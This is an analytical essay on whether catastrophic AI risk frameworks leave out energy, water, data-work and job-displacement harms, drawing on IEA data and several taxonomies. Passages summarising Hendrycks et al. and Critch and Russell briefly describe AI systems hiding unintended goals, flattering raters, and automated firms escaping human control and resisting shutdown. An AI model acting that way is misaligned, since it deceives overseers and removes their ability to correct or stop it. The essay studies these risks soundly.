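# Environmental and Labor Harms in Catastrophic AI Risk Frameworks

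## Four harms and two kinds of risk list

Researchers have documented four harms from training and using artificial intelligence (AI) systems: energy use and the resulting carbon emissions, water use, poor treatment of people who do data work, and job displacement. Data work is the paid labeling, rating, filtering and writing of material for training and testing models, which takes a large amount of human work. Job displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or pay because AI does work that people did.

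Writers on the dangers of AI produce two kinds of list. A harm taxonomy is a structured list of the ways a technology hurts people or the environment, including harms already happening. Most harm taxonomies for language models cover energy, water and jobs, as DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy does, and some cover data work. A catastrophic risk framework covers only the risk of very large harm, above its own threshold for deaths, financial losses or irreversibility. Most of these frameworks leave out some or all of the four harms. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on the size of the harms and partly on the frameworks' purpose.

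### Where the harms arise

Making and running AI models takes energy, water and data work. Manufacturers make the chips, and construction firms build data centers, which are buildings full of servers with their own power supply and cooling. A developer runs those servers for weeks or months to train a model. People do the data work, writing example answers for the model to imitate and rating the answers it produces. Once the model is on sale, every question a user asks it uses a little more electricity. The energy, carbon, water, minerals and waste involved in this process make up AI's environmental footprint.

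Job displacement comes from what models can do. Training a model that nobody wants still uses electricity, water and raters' time, but the model puts no one out of work. If a developer trained an equally capable model on half the electricity, the footprint of training would shrink, but job displacement would stay the same, or get worse because the model would be cheaper to use.

This matters because many of the frameworks start from catastrophic things a model could do or help someone else do. Job displacement at least fits that description, whereas a data center's water use doesn't.

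The distinction is not entirely clear, though, because what a model can do affects how people use it, and so how much power it draws. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, found that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so that a simple text query now typically takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. But according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, newer uses can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text generation. These include making video, long reasoning, and "agentic" tasks in which a model works through many steps by itself. More capable models make more energy-intensive uses possible, and total consumption rises even as the energy needed for a given task falls.

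### How large the harms are now

Electricity use is the easiest to measure. The IEA estimated that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, in 2025. World consumption that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centers used about 1.7% of it. Their demand grew by 17% during 2025, and demand from AI-focused data centers grew by 50%.

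In April the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh by 2030. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA raised this to about 1,000 TWh in November, in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*. The newer forecast uses the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, so it depends on what governments say they will do (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, according to InternetUA's *Викиди вуглецю від дата-центрів для ШІ зростуть на 70% до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Guardian*'s coverage.

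Even the figure for the recent past is an estimate. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) puts data centers' electricity use at 447 TWh in 2025, about 8% below the IEA's number, and 565 TWh in 2026. The figures are uncertain partly because technology companies disclose little, and the IEA asks them for more systematic reporting.

Data centers' carbon emissions are expected to grow more slowly than their electricity use. Kitson reports that the IEA expects their emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use doubles, which implies about 15% less carbon per unit of electricity than now. The energy mix varies a lot by region. By 2030 the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of data centers' electricity in the United States, coal to supply nearly half in China, and renewables to supply around 70% in the European Union. In its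 April projections, the IEA expected data centers' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

The 2% figure can be used to argue that this problem is small, and Vanderbauwhede's *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* to argue that it is large. Vanderbauwhede adds "embodied" emissions, those from manufacturing servers and constructing data centers, to the emissions from running them, and models the total under growth scenarios from the IEA and the consultancy McKinsey. In the worst case, embodied emissions are of the same order as operating emissions, and AI data centers use up the entire global CO₂ budget by 2040. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because this worst case assumes the industry gets the growth it hopes for, and the IEA thinks shortages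 of chips, grid connections and power equipment are making the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. But Vanderbauwhede is right that counting only electricity misses part of the carbon, and the IEA also thinks demand after 2030 could be higher than expected.

Water use is harder to measure. Data centers evaporate water to cool their servers, power stations use it to generate the electricity, and chip factories need very pure water for rinsing. Estimates differ widely depending on which of these they include. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers and what this could mean for artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) gives one of the few recent figures for AI alone, between 312.5 and 764.6 billion liters in 2025. De Vries-Gao had to work from estimates of AI's electricity use because companies do not report AI's water use separately. A global total is also an odd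 way to measure this harm, because it counts a liter drawn from a river in a wet region the same as a liter drawn from a falling aquifer, even though the effects on people nearby are very different.

There is no good count of data workers. *Working Without Borders* (World Bank, 2023) provides the closest figure, estimating that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work online. That includes translators, programmers and designers as well as people who label images or rate a chatbot's answers, and nobody knows what fraction are data workers. The estimate can also miss people who do data work as employees of outsourcing firms. The number of data workers is probably in the millions, and any more precise figure would need a clear source. Even a good count would not measure how employers and platforms harm these workers through low pay, insecure contracts and, for some, days spent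 looking at violent or sexual material.

On job displacement, the investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month over 42 months, while US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. Wilkins reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026) that October 2026 accounted for only about 1,200 of the layoffs, and names marketing, graphic design, customer service and tech as the fields under pressure.

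The count could be too high or too low. *高盛AI报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial portal CFi.CN, notes that it covers only cuts that companies publicly announced and blamed on AI. Faisal, in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (2026), complains that the bank has not shown how it counts them. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and Wilkins thinks it is premature to blame AI alone because he sees little evidence of productivity gains. A layoff count also misses freelancers who lose commissions and graduates who can't find work. Faisal cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% below its expected level, a shortfall that firms can cause without laying anyone off.

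Goldman also estimates that data center construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend, more than the layoffs. These jobs help the economy as a whole somewhat, but do little for a graphic designer who loses work. CFi.CN adds that the construction jobs may disappear once the buildings are finished.

A low count so far is also weak evidence about future job losses. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11, and its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). If Briggs is right, the full size of the harm won't be visible until the next recession.

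### What each kind of list is for

People use a harm taxonomy as a checklist. Developers go through it before releasing a product, auditors go through it afterwards, and researchers use it to find harms nobody has studied. The worst flaw a taxonomy can have is a missing harm, so its authors have good reason to be inclusive. They can list harms that are small, local or slow, and put harms that are certain next to speculative ones. As a result, a taxonomy gives its users little help in deciding which harms to address first.

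A catastrophic risk framework is meant to set priorities and often to trigger action. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. A typical commitment has an "if-then" form, in which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model can do something dangerous. Every entry in such a document needs a test, a threshold and someone with the authority to act. No company could carry out a framework that included every harm of AI, so a framework has to omit some.

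The harms also differ in when evidence becomes available. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This dilemma is most severe for harms that haven't happened yet. Electricity meters and payrolls already provide some imperfect data on energy use and job losses, so ordinary environmental and labor law can at least begin to address them, and there is less need for a special framework to reason about them in advance.

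Someone can omit a harm from a catastrophic risk framework and still think it serious. The omission is only a problem if nothing else addresses the harm, or if the framework draws attention, money and legal force that would otherwise have gone to it. Critics of these frameworks worry about this, and whether they are right depends on what governments and companies do with the rest of the list, not on how catastrophic risk is defined.

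A single document can also include both kinds of list. The summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists environmental harm and the displacement of workers alongside "catastrophic outcomes" from capabilities that outpace risk management. The panel says it concentrates on some of the most pressing issues and does not try to cover the full range. It can combine the two because its job is to inform governments, and no company has to stop training a model when a harm on its list occurs.

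### Existential risk and risk factors

Some frameworks set a higher threshold than catastrophe in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of that happening. Both definitions cover extinction as well as futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost, such as a permanent collapse of civilization or a tyranny that no one can ever overthrow.

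Both definitions depend mostly on permanence. A disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people and still fall outside them if the survivors could rebuild. None of the four harms comes close to meeting either definition at its present size, since using 1.7% of the world's electricity and laying off 208,000 people do not destroy humanity's potential.

They might still make some other disaster more likely, and Ord has a term for this. A risk factor is something that is not itself a catastrophe but makes one more likely. Let X be an existential catastrophe within some period, say the next hundred years, and let f be the level of the factor. The factor's contribution is the difference between total existential risk with the factor as it is and total existential risk with the factor at its minimum:

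Pr(X | f as it is) − Pr(X | f at minimum)

Suppose, for illustration, that total existential risk is 10% now and would be 9% if the factor were as low as it could go. The factor then contributes one percentage point. This measure is useful because it puts risk factors on the same scale as direct risks. Ord's example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if everyone could be confident of avoiding such a war. Since he puts the total risk at about one in six, great-power war contributes more than a percentage point, even though it might leave many survivors.

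The measure is easy to misuse, partly because the contributions of different factors can't simply be added together. Suppose one percentage point of the 10% comes from a disaster that requires both mass unemployment and a failed harvest. Preventing either one lowers the total to 9%, so each contributes a full point. Preventing both also lowers it to 9%, not to the 8% someone would expect from adding the two contributions.

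AI also usually accounts for only part of a factor. If climate change contributed one point and AI caused 1% of the warming, AI's share would be a hundredth of a point, assuming that risk rises in proportion to warming. If the danger lies beyond some tipping point, a small addition to warming might have no effect, or it might be enough to cross that point.

The formula also needs a causal reading. If people learned that data centers will use far less electricity in 2030 than the IEA expects, many would lower their estimate of existential risk, because the lower use would be evidence that AI development had slowed down. They would learn almost nothing from this about how much the electricity use itself contributes to the risk. Estimating that contribution requires holding AI progress fixed and asking how much risk would go away if the same models ran on less power.

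## DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy of language model harms

A taxonomy can include a harm without estimating how much it adds to existential risk. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks in six areas. Energy use, water use and job losses are in the sixth, "Automation, access, and environmental harms". Nearly all of the researchers worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and they finished the paper in summer 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

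"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" labels a risk "observed" if researchers have already documented it well, and "anticipated" if they have yet to establish how likely it is. The paper concedes that the risks in its sixth area are more abstract and indirect than the rest, and hard to forecast because they depend on the wider economy, but it doesn't consider them less pressing for that reason.

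### The four entries in the sixth area

The taxonomy classifies environmental harm from operating language models as "observed." Data centers' electricity use causes carbon emissions, and their use of fresh water can deplete local resources and damage ecosystems. As evidence, Weidinger and colleagues cite company estimates of the share of machine learning computing demand that comes from inference, or running a finished model to answer users. Amazon's cloud business put that share at 90%, and the chip maker Nvidia put it at 80 to 90%, with training making up the rest.

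These two figures are weak support for the "observed" label. They are company claims about machine learning in general, and they give the split between training and use, not the total. The paper acknowledges that robust data was lacking, and that nobody knew how often people would use language models or how much energy each prompt would take. "Anticipated" would have been more accurate in 2021, though the growth in AI data centers since then makes "observed" easy to defend now.

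"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" rightly doubts that greater efficiency would solve the problem of energy use. If training gets cheaper, developers may train larger models and use as much energy as before or more, an effect known as Jevons paradox. The paper leaves open how much environmental harm would be justified, but suggests that putting a price on the damage from each ton of carbon in a cost-benefit analysis could help answer that question.

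The taxonomy lists job displacement under "Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality", which it classes as an anticipated risk. Language models could automate tasks such as answering customers, translating documents and writing code, so that employers need fewer people. The paper cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that customer service employment would fall by 2029 as companies automated roles, but that demand for translators would grow fast despite better translation software. Weidinger and colleagues conclude from research on industrial robots and early uses of AI that some displacement is likely, but that the risk of widespread unemployment in the short to medium term is relatively low.

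The taxonomy treats the jobs that replace lost ones as a greater concern than the losses themselves. Automation might create a few highly paid "frontier" jobs, such as research, and many badly paid "last-mile" jobs, such as checking a model's output for errors. Income inequality could then get worse even if unemployment hardly changed. The remaining jobs could also get worse. In warehouses, for example, robots removed some safety risks and dull tasks, but some workers now face a faster pace, tighter control and less contact with other people.

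This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2021, but nearly all of that evidence came from other technologies. Weidinger and colleagues also treated any risk that depends on capabilities several years away as out of scope. So their reassurance about unemployment applies to models not much better than those of 2021 and has little bearing on models that can do a day's software work unaided.

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" lists "undermining creative economies" as another anticipated risk. A model can produce a story or song that is different enough from the original to avoid infringing copyright, but similar enough that people buy it instead. The paper compares this to "patent-busting", in which a company makes a drug just different enough from a patented one to take its market. Its examples are stories that a Reddit user generated in the style of Neil Gaiman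 and Terry Pratchett, poems in the style of Robert Frost and Maya Angelou, and a Google tool that helps people write verse like classic American poets. These examples show that imitation was possible, but they don't show that any writer had lost income. The paper also notes that cheap substitutes could give more people access to creative and educational material.

The remaining entry, also "observed", concerns unequal access to the benefits of language models. It differs from the others because the harm is missing out on a benefit. People get less out of a model if they lack a good internet connection, suitable hardware, the relevant skills or a language the model handles well. Developers then find it easier to build products for the groups a model already serves, which widens the gap. The main evidence is a general economic finding that technological progress has been the largest single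 driver of rising global income inequality.

### The environmental argument in "Stochastic Parrots"

Weidinger and colleagues cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), among other sources, on the environmental costs of training. The paper came out a few months earlier and asked whether language models can be too big. Bender, Gebru and colleagues thought environmental cost should be the first consideration at the scale developers had reached.

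Bender and colleagues took their numbers from earlier work by Emma Strubell and others. An average person is responsible for about 5 tons of CO₂ a year, and Strubell's group estimated that one training procedure for a translation model had emitted 284 tons, or about 57 years' worth. The procedure included an automated search through many possible model designs. Training BERT, a much smaller language model, once without such a search took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues added that the computing used for the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years.

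The 284-ton figure was far too high. A group of mostly Google researchers led by David Patterson recalculated it later in 2021 and got about 3.2 tons. Google had an interest in a low number, but it had also run the original search and knew what hardware the search used.

The paper's other argument is about fairness and depends less on the size of the footprint. Bender and colleagues point out that climate change hits the most marginalized communities first, while language technology mostly benefits people who are already well off and speak a well-supported language. They ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which may be underwater by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

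Correcting the 284-ton figure doesn't refute the argument about unfairness, because a small harm can still be unfair if the people who suffer it get nothing in return. But it does affect how much the unfairness matters. One model contributes very little to flooding in Sudan, so the argument is much stronger when applied to the whole industry than to any single training run. The point about languages has probably weakened too, as developers have trained later models on many more languages.

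The DeepMind taxonomy splits Bender and colleagues' argument about environmental harm between two entries. The environmental entry covers energy, carbon and water, and treats the acceptable level of harm as a matter for cost-benefit analysis. The entry on unequal access covers justice and refers readers to Bender and colleagues for more. Neither entry includes their central claim, that the people who bear the environmental harm often miss out on the benefits. A cost-benefit analysis could show a net benefit without addressing that inequality.

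### What changed in 2022

*Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter version published for an academic conference. It still has 21 risks in six areas, but the sixth is now called "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". Unequal access moves from "observed" to "anticipated", with no reason given in the entry. That leaves environmental harm as the only observed risk in the area. The paper covers the other three risks more briefly and omits the Bureau of Labor Statistics projections.

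The environmental entry improves the most. It now separates four levels of impact:

- the energy used to train or operate a model
- emissions from the applications people build with it
- changes in human behavior, such as more consumption or more environmental awareness
- the metals and other materials that go into chips, devices and data centers

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* predicts that a model's applications and its influence on people's behavior will affect total CO₂ emissions more than its own energy use does, and will be harder to measure. If so, the electricity figures that dominate this debate cover the smaller part of the effect. The larger part could raise or lower emissions, since an application might help people cut them.

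The 2022 version also has figures for individual models. Training DeepMind's Gopher reportedly emitted 380 tons of CO₂ equivalent, about as much as 300 passenger round trips between London and New York, and training OpenAI's GPT-3 emitted an estimated 552 tons. These figures are much better evidence than the 2021 paper offered, but they cover only training, and the entry is still called "Environmental harms from operating LMs". Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that most of the available evidence concerned training.

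### Why data work is missing

None of the 21 risks in either version is about data work. Both papers cover only the risks of operating language models and explicitly leave out other concerns, including the working conditions of data annotators, the ethics of hardware supply chains, and the environmental impact of training. Both refer readers to *Ghost Work*, a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri.

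The taxonomy doesn't apply this boundary consistently. Training energy also falls outside it, yet both papers discuss training energy and the 2022 version gives numbers for it. Data work also continues after a model goes on sale, because companies pay people to rate and moderate what it produces. The 2022 version lists content moderation as an example of the low-paid "last-mile" jobs that language models might create, but the taxonomy excludes the people who were already doing this work.

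The same scope sections exclude the risks that catastrophe-focused writers care about most. The 2021 paper leaves out anything that depends on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the 2022 version refers readers to other work for such concerns. Leaving a harm out of this taxonomy clearly did not mean it was considered unimportant.

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) draws a different boundary and so lists different harms. It is a guide for people who evaluate AI systems, written after workshops with experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. It covers a system's whole life, from conception to deployment, and concentrates on harms that people have already documented or that follow directly from current methods. Seven of its categories apply to a "base system", meaning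 one not yet adapted to a particular use. These include environmental cost and "data and content moderation labor", on the same level as bias and privacy. A separate part of the guide, about society, covers effects on other workers' jobs under "labor and creativity".

Solaiman and colleagues give data work its own category, with its own tests. They ask evaluators to compare working conditions with published standards, such as the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Developers should document who did the work, what instructions they had and what they earned. For people who review violent or abusive material, evaluators can check for regular breaks, psychological support and limits on how much each person sees in a session.

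In practice these tests are hard to carry out. No rules require companies to disclose the information, outsourcing obscures who is responsible, and workers in insecure jobs may be afraid to document bad conditions themselves. Environmental harms are also hard to measure, because there is no consensus on what belongs in a system's total footprint. Solaiman and colleagues don't treat these difficulties as reasons to leave the harms out.

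### How common these harms are in other lists

People often say that harm taxonomies routinely include environmental and labor harms. The best available test is a database of these taxonomies, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. They searched academic databases in April 2024, followed up citations and references, and asked experts for suggestions, which produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these using software that learns which papers are likely to be relevant, and found 43 taxonomies. Later recommendations brought the total to 74, containing 1,725 risks.

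The newest release, Version 4, added nine of those lists (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). To sort the risks, Slattery and colleagues started from the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy and changed it whenever a risk didn't fit. They ended up with seven domains and 24 subdomains, and could place 1,506 of the risks (87%) in them.

Subdomain 6.6 covers environmental harm, including the energy data centers consume and the materials used and carbon emitted in making hardware. Subdomain 6.2, "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality", covers job losses, worse jobs and exploitative relations between workers and employers. Data work has no subdomain of its own, but the long description of 6.2 mentions AI companies exploiting refugees, prisoners and people on low incomes for it.

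Domain 6, "Socioeconomic & environmental harms", appears in over 75% of the documents, but it also includes concentration of power, races between AI developers and the failure of governments to regulate. A document can therefore count toward the 75% without mentioning electricity or jobs.

The average list in the repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, so the average subdomain appears in about a third of the lists. Environmental harm would have to appear much more often than that to be in most of them.

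The subdomain descriptions also give a minimum for how many documents mention each harm. The description of environmental harm cites ten documents, all from the original 43, so at least 23% of that set mention it. The description of inequality and employment also cites ten, but its sentence about data work cites only three: Solaiman and colleagues, a report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and a 2023 paper by Weidinger and others at DeepMind. These citations are illustrative, so the true numbers could be a good deal higher.

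The documents aren't independent of each other either. Three of the ten cited for environmental harm are by Weidinger's group, so the database partly measures that team's influence. The group's 2021 paper is the most cited list in the repository, with 1,106 citations by November 2025.

Environmental harm and job losses look common but not routine in AI risk lists, and data work looks rarer. The claim may still be true of taxonomies of language model harms, since only 13 of the repository's 74 documents are specifically about large language models. The repository also shows why data work and training energy are easy to miss, since 62% of the risks whose origins the team could classify arise after deployment and only 13% before it.

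Slattery and colleagues read their results differently. They hope the repository will reduce duplication, and they cite new taxonomies that include socioeconomic and environmental harms as an example of duplication. This is sensible for the domain as a whole, but it could discourage people from writing about data work, which gets little coverage even though its domain is well covered.

Some lists also include both ordinary and catastrophic harms. A 2025 paper by Chin, one of the nine additions in Version 4, analyzes six catastrophic AI risks: environmental risk, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, geopolitical risk, and sudden and gradual loss of control over AI.

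Some writers whose main concern is everyday harm leave out environmental and labor harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI safety research overlooks two risks, the loss of skills through reliance on AI and addiction to chatbots. They searched the technical documents of seven major model families and the papers at leading AI conferences, and found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers from 2025 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health. They reproduce the MIT taxonomy, including its domain for socioeconomic and environmental harms, but exclude that domain from their comparison "with no intent to downplay their importance".

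Chalkidis and Søgaard give no argument for leaving out environmental and labor harms beyond their wish to contrast well-recognized risks with cognitive and mental health ones. The omission matters more than usual because their paper is about neglected risks. They suggest that companies and researchers favor risks that regulators already police, that affect sales, or that are easy to detect in a model's output. A data center's water use and a rater's pay don't show up in a model's output, so by this reasoning they should be among the most neglected risks. The survey can't confirm this because it didn't cover them.

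## The Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks

Of the four harms, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) count only job loss as a danger in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. A few weeks earlier, the center had published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The overview explains to a wide audience how AI could cause a disaster on that scale.

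Hendrycks and colleagues define catastrophes as events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, but set no numerical threshold. They call a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it. They sort the risks by cause into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They label the AI race an "environmental/structural" cause, but "environmental" here means competitive pressure, not nature. Hendrycks kept these four categories in a later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*.

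### Where the harms appear

The malicious use chapter covers bioterrorism, people who deliberately release dangerous AI agents, propaganda, and governments or companies that use AI to entrench their power. Job loss appears once, as a risk factor. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that people whose livelihoods AI has destroyed may grow resentful, and that some may retaliate. Their only support for this is that seemingly stable people sometimes commit mass violence. None of the chapter's recommendations would help displaced workers. The chapter discusses data centers only because they give power to whoever controls them. It doesn't mention their electricity use, their water use, or data work.

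Job loss is far more important in the chapter on the AI race. A company that refuses to replace workers with cheaper AI will lose business to one that does, just as a clothing maker with hand looms would lose to one with industrial looms. Earlier machines made workers more productive, but an AI agent that could do everything a person can do would replace them. It could also work 24 hours a day, and its owner could run many copies at once. This could cause mass unemployment, which would increase inequality and leave people dependent on the owners of AI systems.

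Hendrycks and colleagues think dependence could then turn into what they call enfeeblement. Even if governments provided for everyone who had lost work, people would hand more and more decisions to AI, because it was convenient and because the economy had become too fast and complex to follow. They would have little reason to learn skills, and would eventually lose the knowledge they needed to run civilization themselves. This loss of control would be a catastrophe even if nobody was poor.

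The chapter treats mass unemployment mainly as a step toward losing control, which explains why it recommends safety regulation, documentation of training data, human oversight of important decisions, better cyberdefense, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose retraining, wage insurance or redistribution. Generous benefits wouldn't prevent enfeeblement as the chapter describes it, but they would help people who lose their jobs and reduce their dependence on AI owners, which the chapter itself raises as a problem.

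*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also identifies the AI race as its most worrying category, arguing that an existential catastrophe is most likely to happen because companies and countries fail to cooperate to end such races. Carbon emissions appear in this chapter too, as an analogy. Countries in an arms race can bring about a disaster that none of them wants, just as companies and individuals can together cause climate change by putting their own profit and convenience first.

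The overview comes closest to discussing data work in its recommendation on documentation. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to justify and report where their training data comes from, because they worry about hateful content and personal data. The documentation standard they cite, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Timnit Gebru and others, also includes questions about who collected the data and how much those people were paid, but the overview doesn't mention them.

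The other two chapters discuss none of the four harms. The chapter on organizational risks is about accidents at AI developers, such as a leaked model or a bug that nobody notices. The chapter on rogue AIs is about systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and perhaps hide this. Part of the danger comes from training. People reward a model for answers they think are right, so it can learn to tell them what they want to hear. Data workers provide much of this feedback, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that "we" reward AIs, which leaves out the workers.

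By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss environmental and workplace disasters in other industries throughout the overview. They use the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, to show what happens when a company cuts costs on safety. They use lead, asbestos, CFCs and the radium that poisoned factory workers to show how long it can take to discover that a technology is harmful. They also contrast rogue AIs with oil spills, because oil doesn't resist the people cleaning it up. They clearly know that industrial harms can be large and slow to emerge, but they never consider whether AI's own effects on workers and the environment could be among those harms.

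Near its end, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that ongoing harms, catastrophic risks and existential risks are closely linked, and that ignoring ongoing harms normalizes them and could lead people to "drift into danger". It calls for broad interventions that also address indirect causes of existential risk. Its examples of ongoing harms that could grow into a catastrophe are power concentration, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation.

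Hendrycks and colleagues give each of these a path to catastrophe, but none for energy use, water use or data work. They probably omitted these harms because they didn't see such a path, not because they thought the harms unimportant. Chin did see one for the environment, and includes environmental risk among the six catastrophic risks listed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which cites the overview.

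### Critch and Russell's category for indifferent developers

*TASRA*, which Critch and Russell (2023) published in the same month as the overview, does have a place for environmental harm. Both were at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. They classify "societal-scale" harms, which is a lower bar than catastrophe, because harm to individuals counts if it is widespread enough. Their categories depend on who is accountable and what those people intended:

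- Type 1, diffusion of responsibility: no single group is primarily accountable for the technology.
- Type 2, "bigger than expected": its creators didn't expect a major impact on society.
- Type 3, "worse than expected": they expected a major impact, but not a harmful one.
- Type 4, willful indifference: they anticipated harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence, and allowed it.
- Type 5, criminal weaponization: criminals intended the harm.
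- Type 6, state weaponization: a state intended it.

Critch and Russell include pollution and resource depletion in their description of willful indifference, along with mental illness, misinformation and injustice. They don't mention underpaying data workers, though it could count as injustice.

Critch and Russell say very little about the environmental part of this category. Their only story about willful indifference concerns a company whose automated testing system learns to attract users by making them create problems for each other. Employees complain, but an outside auditor can't understand the system well enough to find fault. Critch and Russell therefore recommend industry standards, audits and AI systems whose decisions people can interpret. Interpretable AI would not help with pollution, because measuring how much water a data center evaporates doesn't require understanding a neural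 network.

Under Type 1, they more helpfully suggest that companies could produce auditable reports on their use of computing, as they already do for money and controlled substances. These reports are meant to catch dangerous activity, but computing use is also a reasonable guide to electricity use, which companies rarely disclose.

Much of the footprint probably belongs under Type 1, which Critch and Russell describe as a "tragedy of the commons", because no single group is accountable for the carbon emissions of the whole AI industry. If one company's data center drains a town's aquifer and the company saw it coming, that is willful indifference instead. Critch and Russell designed their scheme to be exhaustive, so any societal-scale harm from AI has to fit somewhere in it. Its inclusion of pollution is therefore only weak evidence that they considered AI's pollution a serious problem.

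Environmental damage plays a much bigger role in the "production web" story. Companies adopt software that automates management, then engineering, and eventually almost every job. Those that keep human workers can't compete. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade mostly with each other, until they can operate without any human input. Their goals only imitated what business leaders wanted, and they no longer need to please people. They use up farmland, drinking water and even atmospheric oxygen, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these companies too much to shut them down safely.

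The story begins with job displacement and ends with environmental destruction, but it is not about either harm as it exists today. Most displaced workers get generous severance packages, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country. The environmental damage becomes deadly only after people have lost control. Critch and Russell, like Hendrycks and colleagues, take automation seriously because it could weaken human control. Neither paper discusses the electricity, water or data work that AI needed in 2023.

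### The case for leaving these harms out

Hendrycks and colleagues don't say why they leave out energy, water and data work, but people concerned about extinction have made several arguments that could justify the omission.

One argument is that extinction is different in kind because nobody can recover from it. Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument against people who think AI's benefits justify its risks. They think that "since extinction is forever", developers should move slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. Some technology leaders reply that humanity loses access to another galaxy with each year of delay. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humanity could lose the whole cosmos if it goes extinct.

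The same reasoning applies to ordinary harms. A displaced worker may find another job, a utility can replace a gas plant, and a developer can start paying its raters properly, but no one can correct a mistake after extinction. Ord adds in *The Precipice* that future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, so risking their existence for the sake of the present would be shortsighted. Bostrom claims in *Existential Risks* that even the worst disasters so far have not significantly changed total human suffering or happiness.

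The argument can be made without counting future people. About 8 billion people are alive today, so lowering the probability of extinction this century by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 8 million lives in expectation. Few policies on data centers or data work could do as much good. But it is difficult to know whether a given policy would lower the probability by that much.

Extinction is irrecoverable, which is a good reason to give it priority over harms that people can reverse. But the overview treats job loss as a risk factor, and the fact that people can recover from a harm doesn't justify leaving it out as a risk factor. Some environmental harm is also hard to reverse, since the warming a company has already caused will last for centuries even if it stops emitting carbon.

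Another argument is that other institutions already deal with these harms. The British government made this argument when it organized the first AI Safety Summit, held in November 2023. It said that its focus on the most advanced AI was not meant to minimize wider risks such as misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, and that existing international processes and national governments were best placed to address them. This division of labor is sensible if those institutions do their part, which depends on how the laws work in practice.

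The third argument is that effort does the most good where few people are working. Suppose progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to S/R, where S is the importance of the problem and R is what people already spend on it. If two problems are equally important and one gets $10 million a year while the other gets $1 billion, one more dollar does 100 times as much good on the first.

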